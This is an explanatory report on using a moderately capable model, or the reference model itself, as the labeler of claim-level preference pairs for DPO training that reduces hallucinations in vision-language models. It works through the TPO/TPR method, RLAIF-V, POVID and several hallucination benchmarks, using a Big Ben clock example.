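# Can a moderately capable model, or the reference model itself, serve as the labeler when a model corrects its own hallucinations?

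## What are the reference model, the labeler and self-correction?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request and answers in text. These models describe pictures fluently, but they often describe things that are not there. Such an error is called a hallucination, meaning a claim that the model states as true but that its input or the facts do not support. Developers can reduce hallucinations by training a model on pairs of its own answers, one better and one worse, so that it becomes more likely to give answers of the better kind. The model can even write the better answers itself, but something still has to judge which of its statements are better. It is not obvious that the model that made the mistakes, or another only somewhat stronger, is fit to do this.

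### One photograph, three jobs

*A Topic-level Self-Correctional Approach to Mitigate Hallucinations in MLLMs* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with a photograph of the Elizabeth Tower in London, better known as Big Ben. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, here another name for a vision-language model.) The researchers ask a model twice to describe the photograph in detail. One description gives the time on the clock as about 6:20 and the sky as partly cloudy. The other contradicts the first by giving the time as around 10:30, and it calls the architecture modern.

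First the model writes alternatives. The descriptions already contain two times, and asking the model directly about the time produces two more, 10:35 and 9:30. Similar questions about the style and the weather produce "Gothic" and "rainy". A *claim* is a single checkable statement from a longer answer, such as "the clock shows 10:30". *Candidates* are competing claims about the same thing.

A model with the photograph in its input then scores every candidate. It ranks 10:35 highest and 6:20 lowest among the times, Gothic above modern, and partly cloudy above rainy. No person reads the clock, and the ranking is used in place of a verified answer.

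The last step is training. The model rewrites each description in two versions, one with the top-scoring candidates and one with the bottom-scoring ones. The two versions form a *preference pair*, meaning two answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. He and colleagues collected about 21,000 training examples this way.

The *reference model* is the model to be improved, as it stands before training, and it writes the candidates. The *labeler* is whatever judges the candidates or answers. It can be a person. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000 human comparisons of answers, which cost $3,000 to gather. The labeler can also be a large commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, one of the strongest vision-language models of that period. He and colleagues wanted to avoid using either. Their reference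 model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and a rough measure of its size). Their labeler is either LLaVA-NeXT-34B, with 34 billion parameters, or LLaVA-1.5-7B again. The larger model is a *moderately capable labeler*, meaning that it is somewhat stronger than the reference model and well below the best available. Using the reference model as its own judge is called *self-labeling*.

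*Self-correction* is a broader term than self-labeling, because it requires only that the replacement text come from the model's own alternatives. When a 34-billion-parameter model ranks the candidates of a 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller model still corrects itself, although the knowledge of which candidate to keep comes from the larger one.

This report examines a claim from that 2024 paper, in which He, Chen and colleagues write that "a moderately capable model, or even the reference model itself" can do the labeler's job effectively. They argue that scores for small claims tend to be more robust than scores for whole answers, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues had reported in *RLAIF-V* (2024). A later version of the paper, retitled *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024), gives the reference model as an example of a moderately capable model, whereas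 the first version treated it as the more extreme case. The first wording is more careful, because the two labelers differ almost fivefold in size and evidence that one works is not automatically evidence that the other does. Neither version specifies how accurate a labeler must be to count as effective.

### What training takes from a pair

The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It is a shortcut through an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible outcome of this procedure ties the reward of an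 answer to a ratio: how probable the trained model makes the answer, divided by how probable the reference model made it. With that link in hand nobody needs the separate reward model, and training comes down to minimizing one loss, a number that shrinks as the model comes to agree with the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\right], \qquad d_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

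Here *x* is the prompt, including the image. The preferred answer is *y<sub>w</sub>* (*w* for "win") and the rejected one is *y<sub>l</sub>* (*l* for "lose"). The model in training gives answer *y* the probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), and the reference model gives it π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*). In the second formula *i* stands for either *w* or *l*, so *d<sub>w</sub>* and *d<sub>l</sub>* measure how much more probable each answer has become than under the reference model. The reference model stays frozen, and the model in training usually begins as a copy of it, so each fraction starts at 1 and its logarithm at 0. The constant β sets how closely training keeps the model to the reference model. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the preferred answer beats the rejected one. The 𝔼 in front is an average over all the pairs.

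Suppose β = 0.1, the value that Yu and colleagues used in *RLAIF-V*. Before training, the expression inside σ is 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the description with 10:35 and halves the probability of the one with 6:20, the expression rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. If the labels were swapped, so that 6:20 counted as preferred, the same change would raise the loss to about 0.765, so training would push the two probabilities in the opposite directions.

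Nothing in the formula refers to the clock. The loss depends only on the difference between two terms, one for each answer, so anything common to both cancels. This is useful when two descriptions share most of their text, because the words before the first difference cancel and training acts only on the time and what follows it. It also means that a pair only ranks its two answers. If the clock shows 10:35 and the only candidates are 10:30 and 6:20, a perfect labeler prefers 10:30, and DPO makes that false answer more likely relative to the worse one.

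A mislabeled pair does more harm than a missing one. On the first step of training, swapping a pair's labels produces an adjustment of the same size in the opposite direction. Later the effect can grow. Rafailov and colleagues show that each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that increases when the model currently ranks the two against the label. When the labels are correct, this usefully concentrates training on pairs that the model gets wrong. But the weight also increases when the model is right and the label is wrong. If a model has learned from other pairs to favor true clock times, a pair that marks a true time as false gets extra weight and pushes the model harder toward the false time.

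The two answers in a pair can also differ in more than truth. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between two answers into the behavior people want, shallow regularities that happen to accompany it (certain words, say), and random variation in phrasing. A model can lower its loss by learning the shallow regularities. One advantage of self-correction is that both versions come from the same model, so they are similar in style and more of the difference between them is in content.

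### Correcting the training data and correcting the answer

Correction can also happen without training. *Woodpecker* (2023) edits the hallucinated parts of an answer after a model has written it, and it works as an add-on to many models. *PostAlign* (2025) separates training-based methods from post-processing and special ways of generating text, and notes that the latter group often needs extra computing time at every use. Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches in *RLAIF-V*. After training their models, they had the models write 16 or 32 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score.

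Self-correction here happens during training. The corrected descriptions of the Elizabeth Tower are training data that no user reads, and once training ends, the model answers without a labeler to check it. Developers therefore run the labeler only while they build the data, which saves running it for every answer. But the labeler's mistakes last. While a wrong judgment during use would spoil only one answer, one that recurs across thousands of preference pairs changes the model, and with it every later answer about similar things.

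### What the benchmark numbers measure

The evidence on labelers is mostly indirect. Researchers train a model on the labeler's preferences and then measure how much the trained model hallucinates, usually with some of the four tests below.

**Object HalBench** measures how often a model mentions objects that aren't in a photograph. The model describes photographs from COCO, a public collection in which annotators have labeled the objects, and an automatic procedure compares the objects in the text with those labels. The metric comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) and covers only 80 kinds of object. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues added eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable. The benchmark reports both the share of answers with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. If ten descriptions name eight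 objects each, and three of the descriptions each include one invented object, the first rate is 30% and the second is 3.75%.

The description with the clock at 6:20 would pass this test because the picture does contain a clock. The test misses many errors like this. When human annotators corrected model answers for *RLHF-V*, only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, while 20.3% concerned positions and 16.5% concerned numbers. Both rates also ignore what an answer leaves out, so a model can improve its score by describing less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the description mentions.

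Sun and colleagues built **MMHal-Bench**, a set of 96 open-ended questions about pictures. The questions are of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about absent things. They chose questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated, which partly explains high failure rates on the benchmark. A text-only version of GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, using the question, a list of objects in the picture and a human-written reference answer. Ratings of 0 to 2 mean that the answer contains a hallucination. Papers report the average rating (higher is better) and the share of answers with hallucinations (lower is better).

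A grader that cannot see the picture can pass hallucinations and fail valid answers. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases when it judged two models, but *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with GPT-4's score in about 20% of the cases examined by hand, including errors of both kinds. The scale also favors cautious answers, giving a 3 to an uninformative answer without errors and a 2 to a very informative one with a hallucination. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. With 96 questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, so small gaps between labelers mean little here.

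**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,004 images and is still in use, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). He and colleagues use only its yes-or-no questions, which ask whether an object is present, whether it has a certain state, number or action, and whether two objects touch. No grader has to interpret the answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. F1 measures how well the model handles questions whose right answer is "no", combining the share of them it answers correctly with how often its "no" is right. This matters because the models Wang and colleagues tested leaned towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5 was right in 93.2% of the cases where it answered "no", but it answered "no" to only 62.4% of the questions where that was the right answer, for an F1 of 74.7.

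The yes-or-no part of AMBER does not show what a model writes on its own. Sun and colleagues found that a model's answers to such questions sometimes disagree with its own detailed description. The format is still relevant here because the labeler in He and colleagues' method also answers yes-or-no questions about single claims. AMBER comes closer to testing how well a model judges claims than how well it writes.

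Yu, Zhang and colleagues built **RefoMB** to grade free-form answers more reliably. It has 120 images with three instructions each, covering both perception and reasoning, though published comparisons often use a subset of 99 instructions. GPT-4 again grades without seeing the image, but this time it has a written description that averages 706 words. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and human annotators corrected and extended them over at least three rounds. The grader compares the model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction. The comparisons give a trustworthiness win rate, which depends on the number of hallucinations, and an overall win rate, which also takes helpfulness into account. When Yu and colleagues checked 100 verdicts from each benchmark, a human annotator agreed with 96 from RefoMB and 85 from MMHal-Bench.

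RefoMB scores are relative to GPT-4V, a model from 2023, so a trustworthiness win rate of 50% means parity with it. The human evaluation in *RLHF-V* found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers. A model can therefore win most of its comparisons on RefoMB and still make false claims in many of its answers.

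## Why does self-correction need a labeler when correction by an expert does not?

Every preference pair needs one answer marked as preferred. When a person corrects a model's answer, the mark seems to come free of charge, since the corrected version is the one to prefer. He and colleagues point out that this stops working when the model corrects itself. Their argument takes up only a few sentences of the first version of their paper. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

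1. DPO needs to know which answer in each pair is better.
2. An expert's rewrite is better than the original, so it can serve as the preferred answer without further checking.
3. A model's rewrite of its own answer comes from the same fallible writer as the original, so the origin of the two versions doesn't show which is better.
4. Self-correction therefore needs a separate judgment, and whatever supplies it is the labeler.

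A person who looks at the photograph of the Elizabeth Tower and changes 6:20 to 10:35 has presumably read the clock. If the model writes 6:20 and then writes 9:30 when asked again, there is no more reason to trust the second answer than the first.

Knowing which answer is the correction helps identify the right one only if the corrector is more accurate than the model. Suppose an expert reads clocks correctly in 90% of cases and the model in 60%, and that their errors are independent. Then only the expert is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), and only the model is right in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). Where exactly one of them is right, preferring the expert's version gives the correct label 36 times out of 42, or 86% of the time. If the model writes both versions, still with independent errors, only the original is right in 24% of cases and only the rewrite in another 24%, so preferring the rewrite gives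 the correct label half the time. At 95% accuracy, there are fewer pairs in which exactly one version is right, but the rewrite is still the right one in only half of them.

In practice the symmetry is not perfect. Many of the candidates are replies to direct questions, which He and colleagues expect to be more accurate than claims from a long description. Always preferring direct replies should therefore give labels somewhat better than chance, but that rule can't choose between two direct replies, such as 10:35 and 9:30.

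In a later version of the paper, He and colleagues tested their method without the labeler's ranking. With 8,000 training examples, the full method cut the share of answers with an invented object on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 5.9%. When they picked the replacement claims at random, the share was 29.7%. The ranking therefore matters a great deal, but it is odd that the random version helped at all, because random labels should on average teach a model nothing about truth. Perhaps the preferred answer in each pair still tended to be the better one, or perhaps the training made the model mention fewer things.

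The judgment has to be separate from the writing, but the same model can do both. The first version of the paper calls for "an additional labeler model" but allows the reference model to fill that role. Writing a description means producing dozens of claims in a row, while the labeler only answers a yes-or-no question about one claim, with the picture in its input. The model's answer may therefore differ from what it wrote. If it answered yes to every claim it was likely to write, its labels would be no better than chance.

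### Origin is a label with an error rate

The premise about experts is weaker than it looks. He and colleagues themselves write that earlier methods "assume" that experts provide correct modifications.

Human correction is the best case. For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to find the hallucinated parts of an answer and rewrite only those. They preferred this to ranking because annotators often could not agree which of two long answers was better when each had its own flaws, and because even a clear ranking did not provide the correct information, such as the actual time on a clock. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected segments each. After the model was trained on corrections for only 1,400 prompts, the share of its answers with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, although some of that drop may come from other changes Yu and colleagues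 made to the training.

Correction by an expert needs no separate labeler because the expert labels the text while correcting it. An annotator who changes 6:20 to 10:35 has judged that 6:20 is false and 10:35 is true, and the edit records both judgments.

Strong models can do the same job, but with more errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4V, which receives the picture, the smaller model's answer and a reference answer. It scores each sentence for hallucination and changes the faulty ones as little as possible. GPT-4V often hallucinates in its own answers, but it should do better here because fixing a sentence with a reference answer is easier than describing a picture from scratch. Still, the fact that GPT-4V wrote a version is evidence, but not proof, that it is the better answer.

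The value of that evidence depends on how much more accurate one writer is than the other. In the clock example, suppose a model that is right 70% of the time replaces the expert, while the reference model is right 60% of the time. Among pairs where exactly one version is right, preferring the stronger model's version now gives the correct label only 61% of the time. A moderately capable model is roughly in this position. Its authorship alone is poor evidence, so it can only be useful as a judge.

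### Making an answer worse on purpose

Adding mistakes to an existing answer also creates a pair whose better answer is known, without a correction or a labeler. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, a method that does this. It takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data and keeps the existing answers as the preferred ones. GPT-4V then writes the rejected versions by inserting plausible mistakes: objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, wrong relations between objects, and wrong colors. For a picture of two men in a small boat with a television, GPT-4V added fishing poles to the answer.

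This kind of label tolerates errors in the preferred answer better than an expert's correction does. The preferred answer is still the better of the pair as long as the edit adds more errors to the rejected one. This tolerance is useful because language models wrote most training data of this type from text annotations, and Yu and colleagues warn in *RLHF-V* that such data contain hallucinations.

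POVID also adds noise to the picture. At each position in the preferred answer, it takes the model's most probable next word given the noisy picture. In one example, the picture shows a knife and a plate, but after "there are a knife and", moderate noise makes "fork" more probable than "plate", presumably because forks so often accompany knives in the training data. With too much noise, the most probable word becomes "pixel".

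The model makes these errors itself, but the pair still needs no labeler because the researchers know which picture they spoiled. Self-written text therefore needs a labeler only when it is meant to be a correction. Spoiling a picture produces the worse half of a pair, but the better half still has to come from elsewhere. POVID takes it from an existing dataset.

How well this works is not settled. Zhou and colleagues report that the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 66.8% to 50.4% with noise alone, to 39.6% with inserted mistakes alone and to 31.8% with both. When Yu and colleagues tested POVID for *RLAIF-V*, they measured a small gain, 48.1% against 54.5% for the untrained model. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports 31.6% against 51.3%. Yang and colleagues object to inserted mistakes in principle,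 because the model was not going to give the men fishing poles, and making that text less probable does little about the mistakes the model does make.

### Why not leave the writing to the expert?

An expert's correction comes with a fairly reliable label. Self-correction gives up that label and needs a labeler to replace it. Cost is part of the reason for accepting this, but the more interesting reason is that DPO learns poorly from text the model would be very unlikely to write, as an expert's correction can be.

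The explanation starts from the outcome that DPO aims for, which Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, describe as a reweighting of the reference model:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π\* is the ideal trained model, *r* is the reward of answer *y*, and the other symbols are as before. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two equally good descriptions get the same factor. If one was a million times less probable than the other before training because an outsider wrote it, it still is afterward.

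Yang and colleagues also explain how the training stalls. The weight that DPO gives a pair starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an expert's description a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>, and early training raises this to 10<sup>−20</sup>. With β = 0.1 and the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the weight drops to about 0.01. The pair then has little effect on training, although the model would still practically never write the description. Researchers call text that the model might well have written *on-policy*, and text like the expert's *off-policy*.

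Yang and colleagues claim that DPO can never learn strictly off-policy answers, but real corrections are off-policy to varying degrees. The annotators for *RLHF-V* changed a few segments of each answer and left the rest in the model's own words, and training on the result worked. Rewriting whole answers is riskier. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable under LLaVA-1.5-7B than LLaVA's original answers, whereas LLaVA's self-corrections were about as probable as the originals.

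*RLAIF-V* provides the most direct test. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the prompts of the *RLHF-V* dataset in three ways. The first run used the human-corrected data unchanged. The second used pairs of LLaVA's own answers, labeled by LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The third kept LLaVA's own rejected answers but used the human-written text as the preferred answers.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | AMBER accuracy |
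|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| Human corrections | Other models' originals | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Human corrections | LLaVA's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA's own | LLaVA's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |

Replacing the model's own preferred answers with better, human-written ones raised the rate from 10.1% to 25.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that this replacement introduces more superficial patterns in wording.

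The result isn't a clean comparison between human correction and self-correction, because the annotators had corrected answers by five other models, mostly Muffin and the first LLaVA, and none by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The preferred texts in the swapped pairs were therefore other models' answers with some human corrections. A fair test of an expert would use hand-corrected answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B itself.

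A second experiment, by Yu, Xu and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They replaced the preferred answer in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own pairs with a reference answer from the source datasets, and the share of answers with an invented object rose from 13.67% to 24.33%. Many of their prompts came from the *RLHF-V* dataset, so the two experiments may share some human-written text and shouldn't count as fully independent.

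He and colleagues also report an experiment on writing style, but it can't be used as evidence because they explain the same four poor scores differently in two versions of their paper. In the first version, they attribute the scores to training data written by a different model. In the later version, they attribute them to leaving out the step that blends replacement claims smoothly into the description.

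Yu, Xu and colleagues gave the reference answers to the labeler, which is perhaps the neatest response to the problem. Their labeler, a 7-billion-parameter model, reads the reference answer alongside the model's answer and estimates whether the model's answer contains a hallucination. The labels therefore draw on the expert's knowledge, while the training pairs are still made of the model's own answers. They also use the labels to drop every prompt for which all or none of the sampled answers contain hallucinations, which guards against pairs in which the preferred answer is merely less wrong. Without that filter, the hallucination rate rose from 13.67% to 19.00%, even though the training set was nearly twice as large.

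### Borrowed mistakes

Models differ in their mistakes as well as their style, and a preference pair teaches little about a mistake that appears in neither answer. *RLAIF-V* compared models' scores on the eight question types of MMHal-Bench. The pattern of LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores had almost no correlation with Muffin's (−0.09) or the first LLaVA's (−0.08), but a correlation of 0.81 with that of OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model. With only eight types and a dozen questions in each, this is a rough measure, but it fits another of the paper's findings, that preference pairs written and labeled by OmniLMM reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B and several other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. If the two findings are connected, a model can learn from another model's text as long as the two make similar mistakes.

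He et al. compared the kinds of hallucination that an outside model inserted when it wrote rejected answers with the kinds that the reference model produced on its own. The outside model's errors were concentrated in some categories, while the reference model's were spread fairly evenly. The training results are consistent with this. When an outside model rewrote only the preferred answers, 11.3% of the trained model's descriptions contained an invented object. When it also wrote the rejected answers, the rate was 15.6%. By contrast, building the rejected answers from the model's own low-scoring candidates, instead of keeping the originals, lowered the rate slightly, from 6.4% to 5.9%, and raised AMBER accuracy from 76.8% to 82.1%.

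Outside correction can still work. Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on GPT-4V's revisions and the reference answers, so that such text becomes probable, and then run DPO. Nam and Jeong later tested this method and *RLAIF-V*, which trains on the model's own text, on the same base model. In both cases, 8.6% of answers contained an invented object. Expert text can evidently work about as well as the model's own if the model is fine-tuned on it first. This approach depends on GPT-4V, but the added cost is not large. He and colleagues put the cost of a comparable reduction at about $10 with their method and over $30 with GPT-4V as the rewriter. Nam and Jeong's own method reached 4.0% with text that the reference model wrote itself, but their labeler was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a newer model about ten times its size.

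## How does a model score its own alternative claims?

For self-correction, He and colleagues judge claims by scoring each one and comparing scores only within the same narrow topic, such as the time on one clock or the position of one dog. They called this method topic-level preference overwriting (TPO) in 2024 and renamed it topic-level preference rewriting (TPR) for the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

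### From ten descriptions to competing claims

The reference model first describes each picture ten times, each with a different random seed. The descriptions tend to differ where the model is unsure. For example, two descriptions of the Elizabeth Tower gave different times.

A language model then splits every description into claims and rewrites each claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own. It is instructed to leave out opinions, so they never get a score. In one of the paper's examples, a description of a kitchen ends with a sentence describing the layout as "organized and functional", which appears unchanged in both the preferred and the rejected version.

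Next, each claim becomes an open question. "The time on the Big Ben is 3:30" turns into "What time is on the Big Ben?", and the reference model answers with the picture in its input. The question doesn't mention 3:30, so the model makes a new attempt instead of judging the old answer. When He and colleagues left out these direct replies, the trained model gave about twice as many answers with an invented object. Starting from one description instead of ten did less harm.

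The method next identifies which claims compete. It assigns two claims to the same topic only if they pass both a text test and an image test. In the text test, a language model judges whether both sentences describe the same topic. The image test uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text or images so that a program can measure how similar they are. It compares each claim with every small patch of the picture, producing a profile with high values where the patch matches the words. Two claims about the clock should both have their highest values around the dial, and a claim about the weather should have its highest values in the sky. If two profiles have a correlation above 0.9, the method treats the claims as describing the same region.

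The paper illustrates the need for both tests with a black dog and a yellow dog. "The black dog is running" and "the yellow dog carries a ball" are both about what a dog is doing, so the text test alone might group them, and one dog's action could then replace the other's. The image test alone might group "the black dog is on the left" with "the black dog is running", which are about the same dog but aren't alternatives. Even a perfect labeler can't repair such a mistake, because ranking two true claims still marks one as worse. Models trained using only one of the tests produced more than twice as many answers with an invented object as the model trained using both.

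### Scoring four clock times

To score a candidate, the method turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the time on the Big Ben 3:30?", and gives the labeler this question with the picture. It doesn't use a written verdict. It reads the probabilities that the labeler assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its reply and subtracts one from the other:

$$s = p(\text{Yes}) - p(\text{No})$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If a claim contains a "not", the question keeps it, so "yes" always supports the claim.

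The probabilities below are invented for illustration. For simplicity, "yes" and "no" share all the probability between them.

| Candidate time | p(Yes) | p(No) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10:30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9:30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| 6:20 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 |

The preferred description gets 10:35 and the rejected one gets 6:20. The method uses neither of the other two times.

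The four "yes" probabilities add up to 1.80, although the clock can show only one time. The labeler answers each question separately, so its answers can contradict each other, and it would answer "yes" to both 10:35 and 10:30. The probabilities are therefore poor estimates of how likely each time is to be right, but the method uses only their order.

The reference model then rewrites the original description into a preferred and a rejected version. It receives the chosen claims as "tips" and is told to change as little as possible and to follow the tip if it conflicts with the picture. The rejected version would be hard to write without this rule, since it is meant to contain the worst claims. But the rule also applies to the preferred version, so if the labeler has picked a false time, the reference model writes it in even when the picture suggests a different one. The two versions then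 go into DPO as a preference pair.

The later version of the paper adds a schedule that makes the pairs harder as training goes on. For the first 60% of the training rounds, the rejected description gets the lowest-scoring claims. For the next 20% it gets claims from the bottom fifth of the candidates, and for the last 20% it gets claims from the fifth above that. In one example, a table with two pizzas, the harder rejected description differs from the preferred one only by a bowl. The model can learn finer distinctions from such pairs, but they are also harder to label correctly. In the invented example, a labeler is more likely to confuse 10:35 with 9:30 than with 6:20.

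Any score for truth also favors vague claims. "The clock shows some time after ten" is true whenever "the clock shows 10:35" is true, so an ideal labeler would never score the vaguer claim lower. The paper's kitchen example gives some reason for concern, because the preferred description no longer mentions the dishwasher, the refrigerator, the toaster or the bowl. Replacing one claim with another shouldn't remove an object, so perhaps the reference model answered some of the direct questions by denying that the object was there. On average, though, the rewriting doesn't seem to have made the descriptions less informative. He and colleagues had GPT-4V compare the original answer, the answer that the labeler scored highest without any rewriting, and the rewritten answer on 400 examples. GPT-4V chose the rewritten answer as the most informative in 53% of cases and as the most trustworthy in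 47%.

### Why short questions ask less of a labeler

Suppose two descriptions contain twenty claims each and differ in one. To grade the descriptions as a whole, a labeler has to find the difference, check it against the picture, ignore differences in style and turn the result into a grade. If the labeler is instead asked a yes-or-no question about the one claim, it only has to check that claim against the picture. Yu and colleagues make this argument for RLAIF-V, which splits answers in the same way. They add that the wrong parts of a long answer are harder to spot because of its structure and the number of statements it contains.

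In another test, the same labeler graded whole answers using one long prompt with several criteria. People agreed with far fewer of the resulting preferences, and training on them barely reduced hallucinations.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) test the short questions directly in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned a clock on a wall where there was none, but correctly answered no when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" They repeated this with LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 pictures, asking the model about each invented object and deleting those it said were absent. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 49% to 36%.

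This test is one-sided because Chen and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew to be invented. A model that answered "no" to everything would have brought the rate down to zero, but it would also have rejected every real object. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked the same kind of question about both real and invented objects. For both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B, a random real object from the model's descriptions has a higher "yes" probability than a random invented one about 90% to 95% of the time. The separation became slightly worse when Wang and Lai added the description written so far to the question, so a labeler seems to do better when it is given the claim without the surrounding text.

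These results concern only whether an object is present, which may be the easiest kind of claim to check. Splitting an answer simplifies the text but doesn't make the picture any easier to interpret. A model that can't read clock hands will also be unreliable when asked "Is the time 10:35?". A model that gives four different times for one clock probably can't read the hands.

### Ranking claims and counting them

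RLAIF-V uses the same kind of yes-or-no question, but Yu and colleagues count the claims in an answer for which p(No) is greater than p(Yes). An answer with three such claims is preferred to one with five, and it goes into the preference pair with its three doubtful claims still in it. Two answers with the same count don't form a pair. The method keeps at most two pairs per prompt, chosen at random.

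Counting rejected claims favors short answers, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer that can be rejected. To offset this, Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average difference in length is below one word. They also tried scoring answers by the share of claims rejected, but the labels were less accurate and the resulting model hallucinated more, possibly because adding safe, obvious claims, such as that there is a sky, can lower that share.

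The two rules also react differently to a labeler that leans towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5 has such a lean, as its answers on AMBER show. To see what this does, let *z* be the logarithm of p(Yes)/p(No) for a claim when the labeler has no lean. A constant lean adds the same number *b* to *z* for every claim, and the score becomes

$$s = \tanh\!\left(\frac{z + b}{2}\right)$$

The function tanh always increases, so a claim with a higher *z* has a higher score whatever *b* is, and the order within a topic stays the same. But the count includes every claim with *z* below −*b*, so a lean moves the cutoff.

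Suppose the lean multiplies the odds of "yes" by six, which means that *b* is about 1.79. The invented example changes as follows:

| Candidate time | p(Yes) without the lean | p(Yes) with the lean | Score with the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:35 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 10:30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9:30 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 6:20 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The labeler now outputs yes for all four times, but 10:35 still ranks first and 6:20 last, so TPR builds the same pair as before. RLAIF-V loses information because it compares descriptions by how many of their claims were rejected. If two descriptions differ only in the time, one with 10:35 and the other with 6:20, the one with 6:20 has one more rejected claim and ranks lower when the labeler doesn't lean toward yes, but with the lean the two tie and the pair disappears.

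A lean towards "yes" can also reverse a label. Suppose one description has a single claim with a "yes" probability of 0.05, another has two claims at 0.35, and all their other claims are accepted with or without the lean. Without the lean, the first description has one rejected claim and the second has two, so the first is preferred. The lean raises 0.05 to 0.24, which is still a rejection, but it raises 0.35 to 0.76. The counts are now one and zero, so the second is preferred. With a strong lean towards "no", the labeler would reject nearly everything, and the count would mostly measure how many claims an answer contains.

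Models do differ by this much. Wang and Lai found that making a model reject 35% of the objects it had mentioned required a "yes" probability cutoff of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A fixed rule such as "reject when no is more likely than yes" is therefore much more lenient with one model than with another. To address this, they used ranks instead of probabilities, but they ranked each object against objects from other pictures, not against rival claims about the same thing.

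Ranking corrects for a labeler's bias towards "yes" only if the bias is the same for every candidate. If the bias is stronger for familiar things, such as a fork next to a knife, the order can change. Wang and Lai found that the models answered "yes" to between 38% and 56% of the objects they had invented, and that the probabilities for invented and real objects overlapped. A constant bias can't explain this overlap, and ranking doesn't remove it. Some of Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities were also so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounded them to the same value, so Wang and Lai had to compute them more precisely to tell them apart.

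Ranking also rejects a candidate in every topic with at least two different candidates. If the grouping step wrongly puts "the tower is tall" and "the tower is made of stone" in the same topic, one true claim ends up in the rejected description, whereas a count would have rejected neither.

### Who does the side work?

When LLaVA-1.5-7B serves as its own labeler, the same model writes, judges and rewrites. The method also requires splitting the descriptions, turning claims into questions and running the text test for topics, and the two versions of the paper differ on what performs these steps.

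| Task | First version (2024) | Later version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Write descriptions and answer open questions | Reference model | Reference model |
| Split descriptions into claims | Llama 3 | Reference model |
| Turn claims into questions | Llama 3 | Reference model |
| Judge whether two claims share a topic | Llama 3 | Reference model |
| Score the claims | Labeler | Labeler |
| Rewrite the descriptions | Reference model | Reference model |

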